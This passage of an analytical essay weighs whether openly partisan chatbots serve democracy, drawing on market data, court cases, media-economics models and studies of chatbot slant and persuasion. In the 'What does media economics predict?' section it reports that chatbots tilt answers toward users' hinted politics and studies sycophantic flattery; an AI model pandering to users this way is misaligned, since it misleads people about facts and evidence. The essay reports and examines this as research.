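To use the formula, somebody has to turn the answers into numbers. Suppose the scale runs from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right) and k is 0.1. Four chatbots that score −0.6, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.4 have a variance of 0.005, which is below k, so they fail. If an owner replaces the last one with a chatbot that scores 0.8, the variance rises to about 0.34 and the group passes.

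A group of chatbots can also pass the variance test without being balanced. Scores of −1, −1, 0 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, although none of the four chatbots takes the right's side. The formula counts every chatbot equally, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. It also doesn't measure whether disagreement helps people reach the truth, since a chatbot that invents facts can raise the variance as much as one that offers a good but neglected argument.

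Fisher and colleagues rate this approach well for usefulness, fairness and users' control, and badly for safety and clarity. They concede several drawbacks:

- Social and economic barriers may prevent some viewpoints from getting a chatbot at all.
- Contradictory answers from different chatbots may confuse users.
- The number of viewpoints may overload people with information.
- Some of the new chatbots may spread misinformation or encourage harmful political behaviour.
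- Users need to know each chatbot's biases, and owners seldom publish them.

They also say that such a range of chatbots doesn't exist yet, because most models lean liberal. But making a model lean another way is cheap. The University of Notre Dame's *How Chatbots became Political* puts the total cost of two of Rozado's fine-tuned models, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, at about $2,000.

The larger difficulty is that people may rely on only one chatbot. Fisher and colleagues imagine users who combine information from several chatbots or choose one that suits them. Combining sources would expose an error in any one of them, but someone who always asks the chatbot that suits them would never see the correction. According to Hall, research suggests that people prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed.

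Lex Fridman, who interviewed LeCun, suggested that voters on the left and right would have their own models, which might "divide us even more". LeCun replied that every system should have basic safeguards that everybody would accept. Those might stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, but they wouldn't lead a conservative to consult a progressive chatbot. LeCun had earlier compared public debate to science, where researchers disagree until a consensus forms. But scientists publish their claims where opponents can read and test them, while most chatbot answers reach one person in private.

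Schneier and Sanders welcome a choice of chatbots, but in *Will AI break democracy or fix it?* they also warn that personalised news could repeat the experience of social media, with its "hyperpartisan, extremely ideological, frequently false content". They blame the companies' incentives more than the technology, arguing that a company that profits from all political factions will be willing to serve misinformation along with facts.

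Rival editors exposed the Roorback hoax because they could read it. Nobody has shown that partisan chatbots correct one another, so the premise that they would is the weakest of the five on present evidence.

### May adults choose a one-sided adviser?

Most people in democracies accept that an adult may read only newspapers that agree with them. A government that forbade this would be treating citizens as unable to run their own political lives. The same reasoning applies to a person who knowingly picks a socialist or a Christian conservative chatbot, even if a more balanced one would teach them more.

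The argument that users choose their chatbot doesn't cover people who never made that choice. Schneier's exception for disputes and government benefits covers some of them, because a claimant has not agreed to let an official's partisan chatbot judge the claim. X users who come across Arya's replies under someone else's post haven't chosen to use it either.

His comparison with human assistants also has a weakness. A speechwriter who shares a candidate's politics works for the candidate, who can dismiss anyone who follows another agenda. A chatbot's owner controls how it answers and may have different aims from the user. In the same interview Sanders said that informed users know a company's AI model is "ultimately built to serve someone else, not them". Like a newspaper, a partisan chatbot may therefore agree with its user on most subjects but favour its owner's interests where they differ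 from the user's.

It is less clear how many people want a partisan chatbot. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents in his team's study all gave the highest ratings to answers without a slant. In the study by Stray and colleagues, each side slightly preferred answers written for it. The results may differ because Hall's participants judged for themselves which answers were slanted, and people may be slow to see a slant in an answer they agree with. Both studies suggest that many partisans would be content with balance. But the right to choose a one-sided source doesn't depend on how many people exercise it.

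Respect for choice can also support neutrality. One reason Fisher and colleagues give for a neutral chatbot is that it leaves people free to make up their own minds. Someone who values independent judgment could reasonably allow partisan chatbots and still hope most people use something else.

### Do owners have a right to speak through a chatbot?

American law strongly protects newspaper owners. In 1972 the Miami Herald criticised Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A state law entitled candidates to free space to answer such attacks. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law because the government may not tell editors what to print, although the law's supporters had pointed out that many cities had only one newspaper left. Five years earlier, in *Red Lion*, the Court had upheld a right of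 reply on radio.

Fisher and colleagues cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) as a reason why rules on political balance in AI might violate companies' rights. The decision concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks could remove or rank users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws could stand. But the majority said that a company engages in expression when it compiles a feed of other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that the answer might be different if a company left such decisions to an AI model.

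A chatbot's owner doesn't write or select each answer, so neither decision settles whether the answers are speech. A federal court in Florida faced the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother alleged that conversations with one of the company's chatbots had caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the case. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* adds that she still let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output.

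Garcia argued that words are speech only if a human intends to express something with them. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, she relied partly on an earlier ruling that Blackie, a talking cat, was not a "person" and so had no right to free speech.

The free-speech group FIRE takes the opposite view. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warns that without First Amendment protection the government would have "almost limitless power" over the information AI systems provide. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, published the middle position that the First Amendment may protect some but not all of what algorithms produce.

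Openly partisan chatbots probably have a better claim to protection than the one in *Garcia*. An owner who announces a viewpoint and trains a chatbot to argue for it has made an editorial decision that a court can recognise as human expression. The owner's instructions have a stronger claim than each reply does. For example, when Gab's chatbot, Arya, gives only the left's case on a political question, the answer is hard to call Gab's message.

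Even full legal protection wouldn't show that such chatbots are good for a democracy, because the law lets people publish a great deal that others may fairly criticise. Countries also differ in how much they let people publish, so the American cases are of little use in deciding how other countries should treat chatbots.

### Are the alternatives worse?

The fear that all chatbots will share one outlook has some basis. In the study by Stray and colleagues, the ordinary answers of four of the five models were more popular with liberals than with conservatives. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan said in a Washington Post article, republished by Jewish World Review, that the text used to train AI tends to reflect the values of Western, educated and rich societies. If the leading chatbots have similar blind spots, a user who compares them may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

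State-enforced neutrality has its own dangers, because officials would decide what counts as neutral. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE reports that Bailey called this answer "objectively" wrong, though such a ranking is largely a matter of opinion. He didn't sue, but such a threat gives a company a reason to change its answers.

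Missouri Attorney General Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft and Meta, according to his office's statement, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*. His office objects that the companies' chatbots may give biased answers while the companies advertise them as neutral. Officials have less room to make that complaint when a chatbot's owner declares a viewpoint.

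The executive order restricts only federal purchases, so companies can still sell partisan chatbots to everybody else. Hall notes that later guidance also permits partisan judgments if they are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", which may allow a declared viewpoint.

Critics still see the order as pressure on what companies say. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that the order would "strong-arm" companies into following the administration's ideology. In the same article, which Techdirt reprinted as *President Trump's War On "Woke AI" Is A Civil Liberties Nightmare*, EFF concedes that a government may choose to buy services that reflect its own views.

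Politicians of both parties object to government pressure on chatbots' viewpoints. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, called the order's standard an "unspecified, vague definition of ideological neutrality", according to his office. Harriet Hageman, a Republican congresswoman, introduced a bill to hold federal employees accountable if they press AI companies to filter viewpoints, her office announced.

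Officials can also turn rules on balance against one side, as some did with the Fairness Doctrine. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement on chatbot accuracy. A critic in The New Republic found that the statement's only example of a company that might distort answers for ideological reasons was Anthropic. The evidence was a Fox News story about a paper one employee wrote in 2023.

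These examples are good reasons not to let officials define neutrality, but they don't show that openly partisan chatbots are the best remaining option, because the fifth premise considers only two alternatives. Companies can aim for balance voluntarily, as Google says it does with Gemini. Sanders proposes a "public option", a publicly controlled model that would compete with private ones and set a minimum standard for them. He says Singapore and Switzerland have already published open models built by their governments. A public model would need protection from the party in power, but it wouldn't require the state to control anybody else's chatbot.

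Stray and colleagues prefer an information source that everyone trusts to rival sources each trusted by a different hostile group. But they accept that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy, and ask only that some models remain "widely used and broadly trusted". Both kinds could coexist, just as British readers can read a partisan newspaper and watch impartial news. The researchers also leave open whether a chatbot openly aligned with one side could still win broad trust, as mediators close to one party in a conflict sometimes do.

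## Would the market supply a real range of viewpoints?

Rival chatbots can correct one another only if they exist and people use them. By late 2026 there were many chatbots, but two general assistants had most of the users, and neither was openly partisan.

| Chatbot | Share of web visits worldwide, October 2026 | Share of users worldwide, May 2026 | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
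| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 46.4% | 44% |
| Gemini | 24.7% | 27.7% | 24% |
| Claude | 11.7% | 10.3% | 6% |
| Grok | 1.9% | under 5% | 8% |

The web figures, from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), cover the seven largest chatbot sites. The shares of users are estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower, reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The American figures come from a Pew Research Center survey, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), in which people could name several chatbots.

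ChatGPT's lead looks larger when app use is included. The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September, and that no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The estimate leaves out Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot, and it counts every session, so heavy users have more weight.

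By other measures, ChatGPT's lead has shrunk. Its share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, Fortune (2026) reported. On the web, Gemini took most of the share that ChatGPT lost, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). The companies do compete, but users have mostly moved from one general assistant to another.

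Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' market shares. For October's web visits the total is about 0.40, the same as if two and a half equal-sized companies shared the market. A chatbot user still has more choice than a newspaper reader had in one of the 612 smaller American cities with a single daily in 1924, because anyone with an internet connection can open a different chatbot. But each of those cities had its own paper, and an editor's decision to suppress a story affected only that paper's readers, whereas a change to ChatGPT can alter the answers that more than a billion people get.

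### What does it cost to start one?

James Gordon Bennett started the New York Herald in 1835 with about $500. City papers later needed far more capital, but a party boss such as Thurlow Weed could still buy one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and a company must also pay to run a model after training. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) attributes the small number of owners of such models to the resources needed to build and host them.

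However, the owner of an openly partisan chatbot doesn't need to develop a leading model. They can adapt an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, or pay to use another company's. Rozado's two partisan models cost about $2,000 to fine-tune. In another project, he and colleagues turned OpenAI's GPT-5.1 into a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker without any training, by giving it different system prompts and restricting its searches to different news sites. The searches cost about 48 cents per participant, and the charges for using the model were negligible. Most participants could tell which way each chatbot leaned.

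Starting a partisan chatbot by fine-tuning an open model can cost less than starting a party newspaper did. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, suggests that more ideological chatbots could appear as open models catch up with closed ones and fine-tuning becomes easier.

Small firms still face other obstacles. An adapted chatbot may keep the political lean of the model it is built on, as Truth Search did. A firm that rents its model also depends on a supplier who can change the terms or withdraw the service. The largest obstacle is probably finding users. Neither Arya nor Truth Search is among the seven chatbots in Pew's results, where the least used, Character.ai, was used by 3% of American adults. A nineteenth-century party could tell its members they had a duty to subscribe to its paper. A modern party could promote a chatbot in the same way, but none of the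 leading chatbots grew that way.

Variety could also come from the large companies. Andrew Hall told Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, that offering models with different political views "lowers the stakes", since no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone. In his Free Systems essay, he suggests that companies could develop the viewpoints with political groups or open a marketplace where any group could add its own. Users would have more choice without more owners, as if one publisher printed both the Republican and the Democratic paper in a town. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that competition for market share isn't enough, and that users should also have a say in how companies collect data, train models and evaluate answers.

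### Counting chatbots and counting users

The variance formula that Fisher and colleagues propose gives every chatbot equal weight. Suppose that three chatbots have leans of −1 (left), 0 and +1 (right). Their average lean is 0 and their variance is

((−1)² + 0² + 1²) / 3 = 0.67,

whatever their audiences. Now suppose that 80% of users choose the left-leaning chatbot, 15% the neutral one and 5% the right-leaning one. The average lean that a user meets is

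0.80 × (−1) + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 = −0.75.

Weighting the variance by users as well lowers it to 0.29. The unweighted variance would stay at 0.67 even if the right-leaning chatbot had only one user, so a measure that counts chatbots doesn't show whether users are concentrated on a few of them.

The Washington Post's test allows a rough estimate of how far existing chatbots lean. If an answer scores −1 for giving only left-leaning arguments, +1 for giving only right-leaning ones and 0 for giving both, ChatGPT averages −0.77, DeepSeek −0.63, Claude −0.43, and Grok and Gemini −0.07 each. The average of the five is −0.39. Weighted by October's web visits, it is −0.54, because the most popular chatbot was also the most one-sided. The weighted average assumes that visitors to every site ask the same political questions and that the models hadn't changed since June.

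Even when weighted by users, variance doesn't measure whether anyone hears both sides. If half of all users consult only a chatbot at −1 and the other half consult only one at +1, nobody hears both sides, but the average is 0 and the weighted variance is 1, the highest possible on this scale.

### Why rival chatbots may agree

Rozado tested 20 conversational models in four ways. He compared their wording with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, classified their policy recommendations, measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures, and gave them three political quizzes. On the combined score, all 20 leaned left.

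Shared training text may explain part of this. Models leaned slightly left even before any fine-tuning. But Rozado doubts that Wikipedia, journalism and academic papers explain the lean, because they make up only a small part of the training text of models whose data is public. He considers the cause an open question.

The lean was stronger in fine-tuned models. Rozado suggests that the people who rate answers during training may follow prevailing cultural norms or guess what their employers want. He also warns that the difference may be partly an illusion, since models without fine-tuning often write incoherently, which makes their answers hard to score.

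Developers may also train a new model on a stronger model's answers, or use a model instead of people to rate answers. Both methods can carry a political lean from one company's product into another's.

A similar lean appears outside the United States. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German tool that matches a person's views to political parties. The models were closest to left-leaning parties, and this alignment was stronger in larger models. If that pattern holds, companies competing to build more capable models could end up with models whose politics are more alike.

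The agreement is incomplete, though. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models were much more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones, which may give small firms a different starting point. In the study by Stray and colleagues, Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation. On school vouchers and legal protection for hate speech, most models' ordinary answers were more popular with the conservative side. Hall thinks more variety may emerge as the market matures.

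### Does politics decide which chatbot people use?

A party newspaper's politics were a large part of what its readers paid for. People use chatbots to write emails, fix code and plan meals, and as Hall points out, most conversations aren't political. A conservative who finds ChatGPT good at spreadsheets may keep using it even if he dislikes its answers on taxes.

Many people also use whatever assistant comes with their phone or software. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* reports that Gemini is built into Gmail, Android and Chrome, Copilot into Windows, Grok into X, and Meta AI into Facebook and Instagram. An assistant that remembers a user's projects and preferences is also harder to leave, because the user has to explain them again to a new one. A small partisan firm has none of these advantages.

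Politics does sometimes affect which chatbots people use. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense in February 2026 caused a measurable rise in people uninstalling ChatGPT, and that Claude reached first place in Apple's American App Store that month after Anthropic publicly declined a similar contract. Those users were reacting to what the companies did, not to the political lean of the chatbots' answers. More relevant evidence comes from X, where people can ask either Grok or Perplexity to check a post. In preliminary research cited by He and colleagues, Republicans tended to choose Grok.

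### What does media economics predict?

Economists distinguish slant that readers want from slant that owners, journalists or outside interests want. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to chatbots.

The best-known model of slant driven by readers is by the economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer (2005). Their readers dislike inaccurate news, but they also dislike news that contradicts what they believe. Let d be what the facts show, b what a reader believes and n what the newspaper reports. The reader's dissatisfaction is

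χ(n − d)² + φ(n − b)²,

where χ is the weight the reader puts on accuracy and φ the weight on hearing agreeable news. The report that pleases this reader most is n = (χd + φb) / (χ + φ). For example, if the facts are at 0, the reader's belief is at 1 and both weights are equal, the ideal report is at 0.5, halfway between them.

If all readers share a belief, competing papers all slant towards it, and competition lowers their prices but doesn't reduce the slant. If readers disagree, papers divide the market and slant in opposite directions. Someone who reads all of them can get a balanced picture, which is the result defenders of a partisan press need.

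Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2010) tested whether readers or owners explain newspapers' slant. They measured slant by comparing the wording in each paper with the wording used by members of Congress. Republicans, for example, tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". A paper's slant followed its readers' politics, and ownership explained little of the slant.

If the same were true of chatbots, some leading company should by now be offering conservative Americans a reliably conservative one. Instead, most leading chatbots lean left, although the country is about evenly divided. At present, how companies build models seems to matter more than what users want. The owner's politics don't explain the pattern well either, because Grok has often scored as left-leaning despite Musk's views.

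A newspaper that wanted to please both sides had to print two editions, but a chatbot can give each user a different answer. *AI Pandering* describes conversations between chatbots and simulated users who hinted at their politics without stating them. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different confidence in the same facts. These adjustments were largest for users with extreme views.

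A company whose chatbot adapts to the person asking has less reason to launch a separate partisan product. This adaptation also weakens the reassuring part of Mullainathan and Shleifer's result, because someone who consults four chatbots learns little about the other side if all four adapt to that person.

Concentration matters most for slant that comes from outside interests. Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat (2006) modelled how governments capture news outlets and found that capture is harder when there are many independent outlets. Anyone seeking to influence most chatbot answers could start with two companies, since ChatGPT and Gemini had 81.3% of web visits to chatbots in October.

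It is hard to tell which kind of slant a given chatbot has. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* notes that researchers cannot observe how companies divide their work on a model's behaviour or how users differ from one product to another.

### What slant do Americans see, and what do they prefer?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest survey of how Americans see chatbots' politics. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed people pairs of anonymised answers to compare. 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgments, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). To get questions that people might really ask, the researchers invited respondents to suggest more and used some of the suggestions.

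On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. On average, respondents saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, with a slant four times as strong as Google's, and xAI's as the second most. They saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as close to neutral. In a new round covering major models released by late summer 2025, Grok ranked furthest to the left, and only Gemini did not lean noticeably left.

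One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and respondents saw the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers asked a Google model to be neutral, it gave an answer with strong arguments from both sides.

Respondents also rated the quality of the answers. Democrats and Republicans each gave answers slanted toward their own side higher marks than the other party did. But *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest marks to answers without a slant. They were also more willing to consider using a model after the researchers had told it to be neutral.

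If people choose chatbots as they rated these answers, openly partisan ones will continue to have few users, even though they are cheap to make. But people may have missed the slant in answers they agreed with, and rating one anonymous answer is different from choosing an assistant to use for months. Hall, who is a paid adviser to Meta on other matters, accepts that the neutrality people want on reflection may conflict with what they enjoy in the moment.

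### Do people choose chatbots that agree with them?

In one experiment by He and colleagues, 293 Americans chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. They saw examples of each one's sources, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for the first and Fox News and Breitbart for the second, but no political labels. Among liberals, 88.8% picked the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Participants had no neutral option, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer a partisan chatbot to a balanced one.

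Other experiments found a milder preference for agreement. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* reports three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. When people wrote their own questions, there was only limited evidence that they sought agreement. But they rated answers that contradicted their views as the least credible, and when choosing arguments to read, they chose more that supported their own view.

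The evidence about flattery also conflicts. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a review, cites a study in which chatbots that flattered and agreed with users validated their opinions almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred those chatbots. But when Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, made a chatbot more flattering, users found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. Their ordinary chatbot already gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial inclination than against it, which may be close to what people like. The researchers also compared 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery.

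In the study by Stray and colleagues, the small gap in approval between partisan and balanced answers shrank to 2% at most when people rated whether an answer was fair. So there seems to be some demand for partisan chatbots, but it is modest and probably strongest on subjects such as abortion.

### Would varied chatbots divide their users?

Rozado sees risks whether or not chatbots' politics become more varied. If they all lean the same way, society may lose useful disagreement, or split into people who trust AI and people who see it as a tool of manipulation. If they lean different ways, people may choose the ones that reinforce their beliefs, which would deepen polarisation. He recommends that companies keep their chatbots factual and neutral on disputes about values.

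His second warning is that people would sort themselves by politics and grow further apart as a result. The choices people made between the two fact-checkers suggest that they would sort themselves this way, but it is less clear that sorting would push them further apart.

A study by He and colleagues found that partisan chatbots could correct people on both sides. On a five-point scale, people's trust in a headline rose by about one point when a chatbot correctly called it true and fell by about 0.8 points when a chatbot correctly called it false. The chatbot's politics made little difference, except when a true headline didn't suit people's side. Their trust in those headlines rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant from them.

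But people also believed the chatbots' mistakes. Trust in true headlines fell by about a point when a chatbot wrongly called them false. Both chatbots usually got the facts right, partly because the researchers had told them to consult fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible. The owner of a commercial partisan chatbot doesn't have to give it that instruction, so its users might end up further from the truth.

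Conlon and Schwardmann's findings are more reassuring. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions on topics such as investments, charitable giving and public policy, recorded which way each person leaned, and let some of them consult a chatbot. The advice favoured the way each person already leaned, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. Even a more flattering chatbot didn't drive people apart. But none of these chatbots was built to promote a party, and most of the decisions had little to do with partisan identity.

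Contact with the other side's chatbot may reduce hostility. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used a chatbot that spoke as a Democratic consumer and debated whether cats or dogs are better. It was instructed to avoid politics and acknowledge what was reasonable in the other person's view. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied both a chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant, so some participants met an opponent who agreed with them or an ally who didn't.

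Both experiments set up conversations that people might not seek out themselves. If people use only chatbots that share their politics, few will have such conversations. The results therefore support having partisan chatbots that people from the other side also use. The fact that 35.8% of conservatives picked the left-leaning fact-checker suggests that some would.

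## Do chatbots move opinion more than newspapers and television do?

A chatbot can change people's minds on a political question in a single conversation, and in experiments it does so better than skilled human persuaders. That doesn't show that chatbots influence politics more than newspapers and television do. Few people have such conversations, and most chatbot research measures opinions a few minutes after the conversation, while the best media research measures votes.

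### The persuasion rate

To compare the influence of different media, economists use the persuasion rate, the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it changes. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of the field, give the formula

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C)/(e_T − e_C) × 1/(1 − y_0).

T is a group that somebody tries to reach with a message, and C is a comparison group. The shares of each group who do what the message urges, such as voting for a party, are y_T and y_C. The shares who receive the message are e_T and e_C. The share who would have done what it urges without any message is y_0. Researchers often cannot observe y_0, so they use y_C instead.

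For example, suppose that a campaign posts leaflets urging people to vote, and turnout is one percentage point higher in the group it targets than in the comparison group. Only 10% of the targeted group received a leaflet, nobody in the comparison group did, and 80% of people would have voted anyway. Then

f = 100 × 0.01/0.10 × 1/(1 − 0.80) = 50.

The leaflets persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted to do so. Turnout rose by only one point because the leaflets reached so few of these people.

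DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare three studies of news outlets in this way.

| Outlet and election | Change in the vote | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, US president, 2000 | 0.4 points | 11.6% |
| NTV, Russian parliament, 1999 | 2.2 points | 10.2% |
| Washington Post, governor of Virginia, 2005 | 11.2 points | 20.0% |

NTV was the only major Russian television network that did not support the government's party. In Virginia, researchers gave people free newspaper subscriptions a month before the election. The changes in the vote differ so much mainly because few people in each town watched Fox News, whereas nearly everybody given a subscription received the paper. DellaVigna and Gentzkow conclude that partisan news coverage persuades roughly 10 to 20% of the people it reaches who are not already convinced.

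These rates are approximate. An earlier calculation for the same Virginia experiment gave 10.9% instead of 20%. A free subscription to the right-leaning Washington Times also seemed to raise the Democratic vote, perhaps because both papers carried news that favoured the Democratic candidate. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual formula often overstates how many people a message persuades.

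### Fox News

*The Fox News Effect*, by DellaVigna and Kaplan, is the best-known study of partisan television. Fox News started in October 1996, and cable companies in neighbouring towns added it in different years, for reasons that had little to do with local politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan could therefore compare how voting changed between 1996 and 2000 in 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had it. Nationally, this came to about 200,000 votes, or 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, which was probably enough to decide the 2000 presidential election.

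The persuasion rate depends on who counts as a viewer. If everyone who remembered watching Fox News in the past week counts, the channel persuaded 3 to 8% of viewers who were not already Republican voters. If only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch count, the rate is 11 to 28%.

The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that competition limits what one outlet can do. But it did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, although viewers had plenty of time to learn the channel's slant. DellaVigna and Kaplan think viewers may not correct enough for a slant they know about.

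Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News on cable in fact had it. With better data, the same method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu also estimated Fox News's effect using its channel number on the cable box. People watch a channel more if it comes early in the list, and Fox News's position varied from place to place mostly by accident. A typical difference in position led people to watch about 2.5 minutes more a week, and the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.3 points among those who watched more. Using the same method for MSNBC, which moved to the left after 2006, they found an effect close to zero, though the estimate was imprecise.

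They then built a model of how people choose channels, change their views and vote, and used it to simulate elections without Fox News. In the simulations, the Republican share of the vote was 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because the channel gained viewers and moved further to the right. The later figures depend heavily on the model, but they suggest that a partisan outlet can gain influence over several elections. No experiment with chatbots has lasted long enough to test whether they can do the same.

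### Newspapers with a declared party

The American party press seems to have changed few votes. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011) treated the openings and closings of daily papers as natural experiments, comparing counties that gained or lost a paper with others in the same state and year. They concentrated on 1869 to 1928, before radio and television took over much of the news.

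Gentzkow and colleagues found that an extra newspaper raised turnout by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the first paper in a county raised it by one point. But when a Republican paper opened or closed, the Republican share of the presidential vote hardly changed. The researchers could rule out an effect above half a point, and could also rule out that partisan papers changed the votes of 3% or more of their readers.

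They offer two explanations, with different implications for chatbots. Readers may have discounted partisan claims because the papers labelled themselves clearly. If so, declaring a chatbot's viewpoint might make it less persuasive. Alternatively, papers may have picked the party their readers already supported, leaving hardly anybody to persuade.

A newspaper can have more influence when it changes sides. Before the 1997 British general election, the Sun, Britain's largest-circulation newspaper, dropped its fierce support for the Conservatives and endorsed Labour. According to published accounts, its owner, Rupert Murdoch, dictated the switch. The Daily Star, the Independent and the Financial Times also endorsed Labour, which they had not done in 1992.

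Ladd and Lenz (2009), in *Exploiting a Rare Communication Shift to Document the Persuasive Power of the News Media*, used a survey in which the same people had been interviewed several times since 1992. They compared 211 voters who read one of these four papers before the switch with 1,382 who did not. Labour's share of the vote rose from 38.9% to 58.3% among the readers and from 32.2% to 43.0% among the others, a difference of 8.6 percentage points. If the readers had changed only as much as the others, about 50% of them would have voted Labour. This implies that the papers persuaded around 17% of the readers who would not otherwise have done so.

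Readers might have differed from other voters in ways that drew them to Labour anyway. Ladd and Lenz therefore compared them with people who had similar past votes, party loyalty, class, income and other characteristics. Depending on the method, they estimate that the papers persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers, with the largest effects among people who had read the same paper for years. Another study of the 1997 campaign found no effect, but its first interviews took place after the papers had announced their endorsements.

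The switch may have mattered because nobody expected it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe similar evidence from the United States, where newspaper endorsements moved voters only when a paper backed a candidate it would not normally support. People seem to learn little from a source that always takes the same line. This helps the defenders of openly partisan chatbots, although the evidence on Fox News suggests that familiarity does not remove the effect altogether.

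### How persuasive are chatbots in experiments?

In a typical experiment, researchers ask people for their opinion on an issue, have them discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then ask again. In experiments published in Science in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and others did this with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. The chatbots shifted opinion most when they gave people a lot of information in long conversations.

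A study in Nature the same year, led by Hause Lin, tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. In its American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Campaigns' video advertisements usually have a considerably smaller effect. The conversations swayed even people with strong party loyalties, and some Trump supporters came to see Kamala Harris more favourably.

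Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. They tested seven leading models on 19,145 people, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion, using 18,978 typed conversations, most of them about British policy questions. Some of the human persuaders had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition, and four were world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's agreement with a policy, compared with a chat about something unrelated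 to politics.

| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |
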